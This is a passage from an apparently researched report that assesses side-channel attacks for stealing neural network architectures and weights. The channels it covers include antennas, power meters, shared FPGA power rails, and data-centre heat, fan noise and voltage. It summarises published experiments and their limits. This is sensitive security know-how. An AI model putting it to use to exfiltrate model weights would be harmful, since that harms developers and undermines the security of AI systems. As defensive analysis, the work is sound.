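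The attack worked only with inputs chosen so that just one weight affected each calculation. An attacker can choose such inputs for an image network, which takes in raw numbers. A language model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so a user can choose the words but not the numbers that reach the first layer. The team accepts that chosen inputs will not work against language models.

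The Kraken team tried a language model anyway, and from further away. Other researchers had already identified architectures at a distance and through obstacles, but the team knew of no earlier search for a language model's weights. They targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model from Meta, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip, and then 100 centimetres away with a sheet of glass in between.

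At 100 centimetres, the team tried to recover three weights, one from each of three sets in the model's first layer. Each was the eighth weight in its calculation, and the team gave the attack the seven before it, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. The team recorded 2 million traces, using 4,000 different inputs 500 times each. The attack ranked the correct value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

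Chance would put the right answer among the top 12 about once in 425 attempts, so three such results are unlikely to be luck unless the team tried many weights. The team presents them as examples and doesn't say how many it tried. A separate test is stronger evidence that the signal depends on the weights. With the antenna 25 centimetres away and 300,000 traces, the team could detect whether a single weight in the model was constant or changing at random.

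Even so, the attack identified only one weight outright in a model with more than a billion. The team estimates that without the seven known weights, an attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. The attacker would also have to hold some of the model's internal numbers fixed, which the team thinks may not be practical. The team calls exploiting this leak "not yet practical", which seems fair.

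It is also unclear whether the antenna was in the far field. The team's formula puts the boundary about 1 centimetre from the chip if the chip itself is the source, but the team acknowledges that the source may be something else. If it is the whole graphics card, and the card is about 30 centimetres long, the same formula puts the boundary at about 1.5 metres, beyond both antenna positions. The signal weakened quickly. At 25 centimetres without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres with it. The team expects metal shielding to stop the leak at such distances, but tested only glass.

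The traces also showed much coarser information about the model's work. Each token that Llama generated produced its own burst of activity, so the number of tokens was visible. Larger batches of requests took visibly longer.

### When parallel arithmetic hides a weight

Parallel calculation helped the Kraken team because many of the calculations used the same weight. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite arrangement, in which many units multiply the same input by different weights. They built such units on an FPGA and measured the power draw of the whole chip. They ran it at 1 megahertz, hundreds of times slower than the Jetson boards, to get clear readings.

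With a single unit running, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its first two weights together. Even then, the correct guess had only a slightly higher correlation with the readings (0.79) than the best wrong guess (0.77). When eight or more units ran in parallel, Brosch and colleagues could not reliably recover any weight from 100,000 traces. In a simulation without noise, the limit was about 15 units.

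An attacker can't get past this limit by recording more traces. In the earlier example of the nurse, her neighbours' electricity use averaged out because it had nothing to do with her shifts. Here every unit works on the same input, so the units' power draw tends to rise and fall together. A wrong guess can then fit the total better than the right one, as happened in the simulation even though it had no noise to average away.

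The limit of eight units would be very restrictive if it held for commercial chips. Kurian and colleagues think the Edge TPU may have 4,096 multipliers. But Brosch and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to accelerators that distribute inputs differently. When the units work on different inputs, their signals behave more like ordinary noise, which an attacker can overcome by collecting more traces.

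The limit also applies only to signals from the chip as a whole. They estimate that, on the FPGA, a probe would have to isolate four or fewer units to get around it. They point to a related result from 2024, when Cheng Gongye and colleagues attacked a highly parallel commercial accelerator and recovered weights only in a simplified case, with all inputs except one set to zero. This suggests that weaker signals are not the only problem for an attacker further away, because a distant antenna picks up all the units together.

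### What the attackers already knew

The number of traces is a poor measure of the threat these experiments demonstrate, because the attackers started with different amounts of help. The table covers the attacks that recovered weights.

| Experiment | What it recovered | Source of the weights | Inputs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues, microcontrollers | small networks, weights to within 0.01 | training | known | about 1,000 per weight |
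| Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*), Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters in two layers | random | known | up to 20 million |
| Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*), Orin Nano | 316 parameters in one layer | random | known | up to 3 million |
| Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*), Orin Nano | 288 weights in one layer | not stated | chosen | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*), RTX 4090 | one weight, and two near misses | training | known | 2 million |
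| Fillo and colleagues, microcontroller | one weight, exactly | set by hand | chosen | 263, after 50,000 for practice |

None of the GPU attacks got beyond the second layer. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker has to calculate their inputs from the weights he has already recovered. With 8-bit weights, he must also separate several of them at once. The BarraCUDA team suggests choosing inputs that would make this easier, but says it does not yet know whether that works in practice.

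Brosch and colleagues repeated their measurements with weights from a network trained to read handwritten digits, instead of random weights, and got similar results. A chip's power draw depends on the bits it handles, wherever they come from. But a network with random weights does nothing useful, so the BarraCUDA team could not show that a stolen copy would work. Only Batina and colleagues could test that, and their networks were far smaller than any worth stealing from an AI company.

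The assumption that the attacker knows the earlier weights is more questionable. In *BarraCUDA* the attacker recovers the weights in order, and so learns the earlier ones through the attack itself. In the RTX 4090 experiment, the team supplied seven of every eight weights, and nobody has shown that an attacker could recover those seven from the same distance.

The assumption that an attacker can practise on known weights is easier to accept, since anyone can buy a second Jetson board. But chips of the same model differ slightly, and Fillo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether what they learned from one board would help against another.

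### From a device in the hand to a data centre

The owner of an edge device can do everything these researchers did, including choosing the inputs and running nothing else on the chip. Pankner and colleagues argue that such access allows attacks that are not feasible in a data centre. After the BarraCUDA team reported its results to Nvidia, Nvidia acknowledged them and recommended that users prevent physical access. This advice is sensible for a data centre, but a company that sells cameras with a model inside cannot follow it.

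In a data centre, the attacker's first difficulty would be knowing the inputs, because a server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch. The BarraCUDA team needed only 500,000 traces instead of 300,000 when it used a batch of 16 images, but it knew all 16. In its tests for leakage, the Kraken team filled each batch with copies of one input. A customer of an AI service doesn't know the other users' prompts in a batch, so he can't predict their share of the signal. An employee with access to everyone's prompts could, although such an employee may have easier ways to steal the weights.

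The chips are also bigger. BarraCUDA predicts that attacking a large GPU would mean finding all its processing blocks and perhaps putting a probe on each, at a higher cost. Other programs running on the same chip could add noise. A model as large as DeepSeek R1 has to be spread over several GPUs, so a probe on one would pick up only part of the model.

Heat makes it even harder to get close to the chip. The Jetson boards ran without their heat sinks, cooled by a simple fan. The Kraken team warns that removing the heat sink from a card like the RTX 4090 could damage it or make it shut down, which would give the attacker away. Data-centre accelerators draw even more power, and their operators watch temperatures closely.

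The most exposed models are probably adapted versions of public ones, running in products that anyone can buy, because a thief needs only the weights that were changed. None of these experiments recovered those weights from such a model, and the Kraken team's close-range method would have to work without inputs chosen by the attacker before it could be used on language models.

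## Laboratory experiments with an antenna at a distance

Horvath and colleagues could identify only one weight outright from a metre away, even with a good deal of help. A model's architecture is much easier to recover at that distance. At least two groups have done so with an antenna outside the computer, after a third group did it at the GPU's power cable.

### From the power cable to the next room

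Maia, Xiao and colleagues used the $3 magnetic sensor mentioned earlier in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021, presented at USENIX Security 2022). A GPU idles briefly between the steps of a network, so the current in its power cable drops sharply at each boundary. The team trained a neural network on recordings from 500 models, then used it to label the steps of models it had not been trained on. Its labels were correct 96.8% of the time, and it recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 test models. The attacker needed to record only one run and had to know the size of the inputs, but not their values.

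The sensor had to be within millimetres of the cable, because the magnetic field fades quickly. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, picked up radio emissions instead. A GPU's memory runs on a clock that radiates a radio signal. The signal's strength varies as the processor uses the memory, and each kind of layer uses the memory in its own pattern. The team put an antenna 2 metres from a desktop computer, first in the open and then behind a drywall partition 16 centimetres thick. Both times they could identify most of the layers of two well-known image models, VGG16 and ResNet18.

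They did this by eye, knowing which models they were looking at, and gave no accuracy figure. They call the results preliminary and say the method cannot recover a model's parameters. Very short layers looked alike, and the team couldn't distinguish the layers at all when the model processed images of 28 by 28 pixels.

### ModelSpy

Neither study showed that someone across the room could work out a model he had never seen. Xiao, Feng and colleagues tried to show this in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, using a system they call ModelSpy. The team, from Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and KAIST in South Korea, presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They trained a neural network on data from their own graphics cards and tested it on 260 architectures that were not in the training data. The models in the study had between two and 152 layers and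 included image networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

The target computers used consumer Nvidia graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The antenna was normally 1 metre away, and recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

In its best-known result, ModelSpy matched 97.6% of the recording time to the correct type of layer. This measure is generous, because long layers take up most of the time and short ones are harder to identify. A stricter measure counts the layers that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the recovered list. On average, the list needed 14 corrections per 100 layers. Variants of AlexNet, a simple image network, needed about five, and ResNet-101, a deep one, needed 20. ModelSpy also correctly recovered 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as filter size.

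The team tested walls, distance and interference on one card only, the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 architectures for each condition.

| Condition | Recording time labelled correctly | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
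| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

Walls had little effect, though none of them was metal. Distance had a much larger effect, and at 7 metres the share of time labelled correctly fell to 42.3%. The team puts the working range at 6 metres. They report that a larger antenna worked from more than 10 metres in a preliminary test, but give no accuracy for it.

Even at 5 metres, the recovered architecture may be quite poor. The team also ran the method of Maia and colleagues on ModelSpy's main test recordings. It labelled 87.1% of the recording time correctly, about the same as ModelSpy at 5 metres, but its lists of layers needed 49 corrections for every 100 layers. The two methods may make different kinds of mistakes, so this is only a rough guide to the quality of ModelSpy's lists at that distance. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with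 a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, gives the 97.6% figure just after the 6-metre range, so a reader could easily think ModelSpy achieved 97.6% at 6 metres.

ModelSpy works best when the attacker has trained it on the same kind of card and software as the victim's. When the team trained it on one card and tested it on another of the same generation, the share of time labelled correctly averaged roughly 85% to 92%. Across generations, it averaged 70.5%. Training on models run with PyTorch, a common software library, and testing on models run with TensorFlow, a rival library, gave 66.9%. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%, so an attacker who prepares for both can overcome the difference in software.

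### Why layers carry further than weights

A chip's signal changes far more when the chip switches tasks, as it does at each new layer, than when a single number changes. Maia and colleagues found that the signal they measured depended on the type of operation, not on the values of the numbers. Horvath and colleagues saw a similar imbalance on their RTX 4090, where memory-related emissions were much stronger than those they thought most likely to reveal weights.

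Layers also last much longer than any calculation with a single weight. The $3 sensor took 47,000 readings a second, while the clock of a modern desktop GPU ticks more than a billion times a second. Each reading covered more than 20,000 ticks, so the sensor could pick out most layers but not a single multiplication. A layer's duration also helps to identify it. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, a layer with 64 filters took almost twice as long as a similar one with 32, and one with 128 took almost twice as long again. Some quite different layers took about the same time, and the team suggests recording several runs to tell them apart.

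Repeated runs help in recovering both layers and weights, but they help much more with layers. A model goes through the same layers in the same order whatever the input, so each run produces nearly the same pattern, whereas recovering a weight takes many runs with different, known inputs.

An attacker can also correct mistakes in an inferred architecture, because each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input and certain layers usually follow others. Maia and colleagues used such rules to repair inconsistent estimates. Xiao and colleagues calculate that there are about 10⁷⁰ ways to arrange 100 layers of five types, but an attacker who can read the layers in order doesn't have to search them. Weights follow no such strict rules, so knowing one weight is little help in checking its neighbour.

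### Hiding the layers

Xiao and colleagues suggest two countermeasures, jamming and decoy computations. Their only evidence for jamming is the Wi-Fi test, in which the access point reduced accuracy noticeably at 1 metre but barely at 2 metres. A purpose-built jammer might do better, but the GPU's emissions cover a wide band, and the team acknowledges that jamming all of it could disrupt Wi-Fi. They did not test decoy computations, which would slow the real model down by running dummy models alongside it.

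Maia and colleagues had tested something similar with their sensor on the power cable. A background program hid the model when the program used 45% to 50% of the GPU's capacity, but ordinary light use of the GPU made no difference. A company that ran such a program permanently would lose much of the capacity of an expensive chip.

Adding false steps to the model may be a cheaper defence. Maia and colleagues inserted operations whose results the model never used. Their method identified these operations correctly but couldn't detect that the results went unused, so it produced the wrong architecture. Each added operation delayed the model's answer slightly. An antenna can't trace the flow of data either, so this defence should also work against ModelSpy, although nobody seems to have tried it.

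### What a stolen architecture is worth

Xiao and colleagues tested the recovered architectures by training four of them, all image networks. Their accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the originals', but the team used the originals' training data, which a thief may not have. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that a copy is faithful. In the magnetic-sensor study, copies of AlexNet were more accurate than the original, at about 85% against 82%.

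Knowing a model's architecture can also help an attacker fool it, for instance by altering a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker trains a stand-in for the model, finds altered images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the real model. Xiao and colleagues compared stand-ins based on ModelSpy's results with a combination of stand-ins whose architectures an attacker might guess. Attacks using the ModelSpy stand-ins fooled the target about 23 percentage points more often on one set of images and about 20 points more often on another.

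The advantage depended on how good the guess was. On the first set of images, attacks using the stolen architecture succeeded 56% of the time against ResNet-101, the same rate as attacks using ResNet-34, a smaller published model from the same family. Against a vision transformer, which works quite differently from the other models in the test, attacks using the stolen architecture succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 24% for the combination of guesses.

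If a company uses a published model or an adapted version of one, the architecture isn't secret, and an antenna could at most reveal which model the company chose. Horvath and colleagues treat identifying the model as the first step in stealing the weights the company has changed.

An unpublished design is worth more, but ModelSpy is less suited to stealing it because it can recognise only the layer types and settings in its training data. It would do better with a new arrangement of familiar layers. Even then, an attacker could not learn from the recordings how the developer trained the model, which may be the more valuable secret.

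There is little evidence so far about large language models. ModelSpy's results for variants of BERT, an early language model, needed about nine corrections per 100 layers. Xiao and colleagues also show recordings labelled ChatGPT and Llama and say ModelSpy can detect the main components in them, but report no accuracy figures for them.

### One desktop and a hall of accelerators

Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* correctly explains that ModelSpy cannot obtain weights, training data or source code. Its title is misleading, though, because the ModelSpy team tested consumer graphics cards, not AI servers.

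An antenna in a data centre would pick up signals from many accelerators at once. Accelerators of the same type give off similar signals, which are probably harder to separate from each other than from Wi-Fi. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a computer with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart, but their sensor was right beside the cable. Each GPU may also run different layers of a large model. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to tell the GPUs apart, but leave that to future work.

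Crowding may not always protect the target. Van Eck could pick one computer screen out of many by its frequencies, and accelerators might differ enough for the same approach to work. When several accelerators share the work of each layer, their activity rises and falls together, so their signals might reinforce one another. No published evidence from a data centre supports or contradicts either possibility.

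Data-centre accelerators usually have shorter wiring between processor and memory than consumer cards, so they may radiate less. They also sit in metal cases and racks, which probably block part of the signal. Even with a range of 6 metres, an attacker would usually have to be inside the building.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind in a working data centre, or even on a single server with several accelerators. For now, ModelSpy's accuracy figures apply only to desktop computers.

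The attack is more plausible against a computer near a corridor, a shared wall or a street. Xiao and colleagues imagine a thief posing as a maintenance worker outside an AI company's office, and mention roadside equipment such as smart lamp posts. But a roadside camera may process only one image at a time, and they tested ModelSpy on batches of at least 64 inputs. Larger batches generally produce a stronger signal because they keep more of the GPU busy. However, Liang and colleagues reported a usable signal from single images of 96 pixels square or larger, so small batches don't necessarily prevent the leak.

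## Measurements of power, cooling, sound and heat

Someone who monitors a data centre's power and cooling systems can learn how hard its servers are working, and so whether a job is running. A sensor inside the server can reveal more, including how a model's layers are arranged. But no public study appears to have recovered a model's weights from a cooling system, from sound or from a building's power supply. The experiments that did recover weights from power draw measured it on the chip or its circuit board, and used tiny models. These findings concern natural leakage, and a planted program that deliberately varied the load could send out much more information.

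### A processor's own power meter

Many processors measure their own power draw so that software can manage it. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used the meter in an Intel processor to steal model architectures without a probe or an antenna. The attacker's program ran on the same server as the victim's model but in a separate container, which isolates one customer's programs from another's. The program could still read the meter 1,000 times a second.

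The team trained neural networks on recordings from 10,000 image-recognition architectures and tested them on 1,152 others. From a single recording, DeepTheft listed a model's layers with about 0.25 errors per 100 layers, compared with 14 per 100 for ModelSpy, which used an antenna. The comparison favours DeepTheft because the team trained and tested it on the same computer and took the test models from the same families as the training models.

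The victim's computer was also slow. It ran the models on an ordinary processor, at least 64 images at a time, and the stretches of recording that the team matched to layers averaged about a second each, so a thousand readings a second was plenty. A GPU usually gets through a layer much faster, so the same rate might miss many layers. But GPUs have power meters too. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) lists Nvidia's power-monitoring tools among those that earlier attackers used to recover details of a model's architecture.

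Linux had already restricted the Intel meter to administrators because earlier researchers had shown that it leaked secrets, but programs in containers could still read it. Gao and colleagues reported this to Docker, which makes the container software, and Docker planned a fix for September 2023. Blocking the meter may not be enough, because the team got almost the same accuracy from the processor's clock speed, which ordinary programs could read on a server without containers.

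In either case the attacker needs a program on the victim's server. If a company uses its servers only for its own models, he has to break in first, and by then he may have easier ways to steal the model.

### Weights from the same kind of meter

In *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, Zhang, Ding and Fei recovered model weights using an Intel processor's energy meter. They targeted ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The processor uses slightly different amounts of energy in the two cases, so the meter readings can reveal which occurred. By combining these readings with the model's answers to chosen inputs, they worked out the weights of a five-layer network and of LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s.

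The meter updated only about every 50 microseconds, far too slowly to measure a single ReLU. So the team assumed that the attacker controlled the operating system and could force the processor to repeat the same step 10 million times. The victim's model sat in an enclave, a protected area of the processor meant to keep data secret even from the operating system.

Even with this much control, a single measurement was wrong up to 10% of the time, so the team averaged three to reduce the error rate to 0.1%. Each measurement used about 1,350 joules. A processor drawing 50 watts would take 27 seconds to use that much energy, and the attacker would learn only whether one number inside the network was positive. Most current language models also use smoother activation functions, which don't divide as clearly into two cases.

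The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) says this work made coarse power readings a reliable way to recover all of a model's parameters. That is fair for the small networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, but nothing in their results suggests the method would work on a large model. The leakage is also barely natural, since the attacker has to make the processor repeat the same operations.

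Encryption keys are a more realistic target than model weights for an attacker using slow meters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Lipp and others used the Intel meter to attack two widely used encryption methods, and the survey describes a group that recovered a key from changes in a processor's clock speed. So a thief who could run a program on the right server might do better to target an encrypted model's key than its weights.

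Power draw can also reveal something about a model's training data. Sanjaya and Mishra measured it on two types of microcontroller to try to tell whether a given image had been in the training set. Their best score was 0.907, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They needed physical access to the device and a second, identical one to practise on.

### Accelerators that share a power supply

An FPGA, or reconfigurable chip, can hold several customers' designs at once. Their circuits would share the chip's power wiring, so when one draws more current, the voltage dips slightly for all of them. A customer could build a circuit that senses those dips and use it to spy on another customer.

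Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues recovered weights in this way, to their knowledge for the first time, in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*. Their network was of the simplest kind, with every weight either 1 or −1. The sensing circuit was on the same chip as the network and measured power through the shared wiring, but it needed 25,000 traces, more than 60 times the 400 needed with an oscilloscope connected to the board's power line.

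The experiment gave the attacker a lot of help. He knew the inputs and the architecture, and his sensor started at the same moment as the victim's calculation. The published results cover only the first three weights. A single calculating unit gave too weak a signal on the team's board, so they built 256 copies of it. Dubey and colleagues believe fewer copies would work with more traces. But the copies all did the same calculation, whereas the units of a real accelerator often work with different weights. Brosch and colleagues could not reliably recover any weight from eight or more units working that way.

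Other groups have used shared power wiring to recover a network's structure or its inputs. One group reconstructed images of handwritten digits. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, the blank background of such an image causes less switching in the chip than the digit does, so the digit's outline shows up in the voltage. Lomet and colleagues recovered an accelerator's settings while a processor on the same chip was running Linux, so the leak can survive some ordinary background activity.

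For now the threat is mostly hypothetical. Gao and colleagues noted in 2023 that cloud companies rented each FPGA to only one customer at a time. The threat would become practical if the companies started splitting chips between customers to save money.

### Neighbours in the same hall

Many companies keep their own servers in a multi-tenant data centre, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling. In three studies, Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and others tested what one tenant could learn about its neighbours. They were concerned with sabotage rather than theft. Operators commonly sell about 20% more power capacity than they have, because they assume that tenants won't all need their full share at once. A malicious tenant that knew when its neighbours were busy could overload the supply then. The researchers therefore measured how much power the neighbours were using, and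 did not try to find out what they were computing.

The first study, Islam, Ren and Wierman's *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (2017), used heat. Some of the hot air from a server drifts a few metres and enters other servers, so a tenant can estimate his neighbours' power use from the temperature of the air reaching his own machines. In the study, an attacker could catch 54% of the moments when an overload was possible. He needed a model of how air moved through the hall, and many modern halls keep hot and cold air apart, which weakens or removes the signal.

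The second used fan noise. A server that draws more power gets hotter, and its fans speed up. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that in a quiet laboratory the sound energy rose with roughly the 6.8th power of the server's wattage, so a 10% increase in wattage nearly doubled it.

Conditions were much less favourable in the team's university data centre, where the air conditioning drowned out the fans of the 20 servers tested. Raising the servers' power draw from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts made almost no difference to the total noise. After the team filtered out the low-pitched noise, the same increase multiplied the sound energy by about 1.7, whereas the laboratory formula predicts a factor of about 11.

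The third study, Islam and Ren's *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (2018), measured voltage. A server's power supply switches its current on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a faint ripple on the shared power lines. The ripple grows as the server draws more power. Islam and Ren used it to track the power use of three tenants for 12 hours, and their estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.90 to 0.98. They could separate the tenants because different models of power supply produce ripples at different frequencies. A plain voltage reading would not have worked, because the incoming supply varied by up to 5 volts and the tenants' activity changed it by only a few thousandths of a volt.

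In the table, an "opportunity" is a moment when the attacker could have overloaded the supply.

| Channel | Delay | Range | Opportunities caught | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | a minute or more | 5 to 10 metres | 54% | 53% |
| Fan noise | up to about a minute | 5 to 10 metres | 54% | 48% |
| Voltage | about a second | along the shared power lines | 64% | 50% |

Success in half of all attempts is well above chance, because in the voltage study an opportunity existed only 7.5% of the time. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies had different settings.

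The voltage channel is the most worrying of the three, because it is fast and isn't limited to the nearest racks. But the team tested it on only 13 servers with a shared capacity of 1.25 kilowatts, roughly what a single high-end AI accelerator can draw today. They also worked out how to extend the method to the more complicated wiring of large halls, where each tenant has at least a full rack of servers.

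### Liquid cooling and coil noise

All three studies examined air-cooled servers. In 2018, according to Islam and colleagues, liquid cooling was used mainly in supercomputers. Many AI accelerators now use it. It removes or quietens the fans, and most of the heat leaves through pipes instead of drifting to neighbouring servers. Someone with access to the pipes could measure that heat and would probably get a cleaner estimate of the total load than from the air, but the measurement would still be slow and would combine the heat of many chips.

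The fan-noise study also mentions the sound of coils and capacitors but treats it as minor compared with the fans. That sound could matter more in a liquid-cooled hall. Unlike a fan, a coil responds to the current almost at once and can vibrate thousands of times a second. In principle, its sound could track the layers of a model, since DeepTheft tracked them with 1,000 readings a second on a slow processor. None of these studies tested this on an AI model, and a microphone in a data centre would pick up many coils at once.

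### Why the detail disappears

A training run lasts for days or weeks. Computing one layer takes between a few millionths of a second and about a second, and a calculation with a single weight takes about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Before the signal leaves the building, a series of components smooths out its rapid changes. Capacitors beside the chip and in the server's power supply store charge and release it when demand jumps. In the cooling system, metal and coolant warm slowly, which has the same effect. Long-lasting changes can therefore still be measured outside, while short ones are averaged out.

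The blurring is severe. If the model with 70 billion weights described earlier produces 25 tokens a second, it goes through all its weights 25 times a second, or 1,750 weights every nanosecond.

| Channel | Length of one reading | Weights used in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's meter at its fastest (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 microseconds | 88 million |
| Processor's meter in *DeepTheft* | 1 millisecond | 1.75 billion |
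| Voltage on shared power lines | 1 second | the whole model, 25 times |
| Fan noise | 10 seconds | the whole model, 250 times |

The model would use all its weights many times during a single reading of the voltage or the fan noise, so two models with the same architecture but different weights would give almost the same reading. Measuring the voltage faster would help only up to a point, because the ripple repeats about every 14 microseconds, and the model uses 25 million weights in that time.

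An attacker measuring at the chip can overcome a weak signal by repeating the measurement. This is much harder with a slow channel, because each reading also includes random fluctuations from everything else the chip does during the reading. If those fluctuations are independent of one another, readings that last a million times longer require about a million times as many repetitions to reveal the same weight.

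BarraCUDA needed about 300,000 traces for each 8-bit weight, with a probe beside the chip. Lengthening each reading from a nanosecond to a millisecond would raise that to 300 billion traces, which would take nearly ten years to record for each weight. With one-second readings, it would take nearly ten million years. This rough calculation favours the attacker, since it assumes that he knows every input and has a perfectly precise meter.

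Other chips add further noise. If 10,000 accelerators work independently, their combined fluctuations are about 100 times as large as those of one, so picking out a signal from one of them takes about 10,000 times as many readings. This may be why published attacks on weights take their measurements so close to the chip. Sanjaya and Mishra's summary of earlier work lists weights and other secrets recovered from processors, microcontrollers, FPGAs and custom chips, but none recovered from a building's power or cooling.

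The same summing of many machines' power draw can make a large job easier to notice. In a training run, thousands of accelerators tend to alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the hall's power draw may rise and fall regularly. Someone with a meter on the building's supply could probably see when a large run started and stopped, and might be able to tell training from the less regular work of answering users' requests. It is much less clear whether they could tell one model from another. The workloads in the voltage study came from web companies and scientific computing centres, so its results are weak evidence of how distinctive an AI model would look from outside.

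## Simulations and calculations of how much can leak

None of the laboratory attacks on graphics processors got beyond a model's second layer. The signals may have been too faint and the recordings too short, problems that better equipment and more time would solve. Or a neural network may be hard to reconstruct however good the recording is. Qaiss and colleagues tested the second possibility in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) by simulating recordings with no noise. Three of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the BarraCUDA attack.

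### A perfect view of the chip

As a chip adds up the products of weights and inputs, its power draw depends partly on how many bits of the running total change at each step. In the simulation, the attacker knew the model's architecture and inputs, and saw exactly how many bits changed for every weight in the network, a clearer view than any real sensor gives. He worked through the weights in order, using correlation analysis to test every 16-bit number between about −5 and 5 for each. He calculated each running total from the weights he had already estimated.

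The main target was a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorted small photographs into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker could not recover every weight exactly, though the first layer was easy to recover. The same kind of attack on AES, a widely used cipher, recovered the whole key from fewer than ten traces.

AES scrambles its data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the key typically alters about half the bits the attacker is trying to predict. A wrong guess at the key therefore makes wrong predictions for almost every trace. In a neural network, a slightly wrong weight changes the running total only slightly, and rounding often removes the difference.

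### How rounding hides a weight

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. The running total is 812, the next input is 2, and an attacker wants to know whether the next weight is 1.31 or 1.32. The product is 2.62 or 2.64, so the new total is 814.62 or 814.64. Both round to 815, so the attacker can't tell which weight was used. If the running total had been 8.12, the new total would have been 10.74 or 10.76. These round to 10.7 and 10.8, so the attacker could have told the two weights apart.

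The 16-bit numbers in the simulation keep 11 binary digits, or a little more than three decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, but about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Running totals tend to grow as the products accumulate, so the later weights in a long sum are harder to recover.

Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with the nearest values that the 16-bit format can store. For the second weight in a sum, the correct value and its neighbour gave the same running total for about half of all inputs. For the last weights in long sums, the share approached 100%. To tell the two values apart, an attacker needs at least one input for which the totals differ. If only one input in 10,000 does this, the attacker needs about 10,000 traces on average to see it once, even with perfect instruments.

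The first weight in a sum is hard to recover for a different reason. Computers store such numbers in two parts, the digits and an exponent that gives the scale. If two candidates have the same digits but different exponents, their products have almost the same number of 1s in binary. With the best-fitting wrong exponent, the count differed from the correct one by at most one in at least 98% of cases. An attacker can use such a small difference when there is no noise, but ordinary noise would hide most of it. This may explain why the attack by Fillo and colleagues on a real microcontroller at first kept choosing a value 256 times too small. Since 256 is a power of two, that value had the right digits and the wrong exponent.

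### Why deeper layers are harder

To tell two candidate weights apart, an attacker needs to observe them multiplying many different numbers. Data in a cipher stays varied from start to finish, but the numbers reaching a classifier's deeper layers vary less, and some are always zero, because the layers gradually remove information that isn't useful for classification. A weight that only ever multiplies zero affects neither the power draw nor the model's answers.

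The loss of variety is much worse in a network with random weights, such as the one the BarraCUDA team attacked. Qaiss and colleagues tried two common ways of choosing random weights. With one, the numbers soon grew too large for the 16-bit format, and with the other they shrank towards zero. With either, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, while it could recover weights from much deeper layers of a trained network. Real photographs also worked better than random pixels in nearly every layer. Testing on a random network therefore makes the attack on deeper layers look harder than it would be on a trained one.

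### Approximate copies

Small errors in a stolen network often disappear. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals returned to their original values within a few steps. Rounding hides a weight's exact value, but it also makes that value less important. Setting negative numbers to zero removes some errors too.

A thief who only wants a copy that classifies as well as the original therefore needs far fewer traces. The table gives the results without noise. The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, since an approximate key is useless.

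| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 bytes of key | fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both image models, are of similar size, so depth seems to matter much more than the number of weights. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are not much evidence for that, and the VGG-11 results don't fit it well. The second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed about 256,000, but 20,000 were enough for the whole model.

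The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. The team stopped at 200,000 traces because that attempt alone took about 2,400 hours of GPU time and cost more than $5,000. A state could spend more. At the same price per weight, attacking a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $33 million with 200,000 traces and about $2 billion with 12 million traces. Those figures are, respectively, well below and well above what a leading developer can spend on training.

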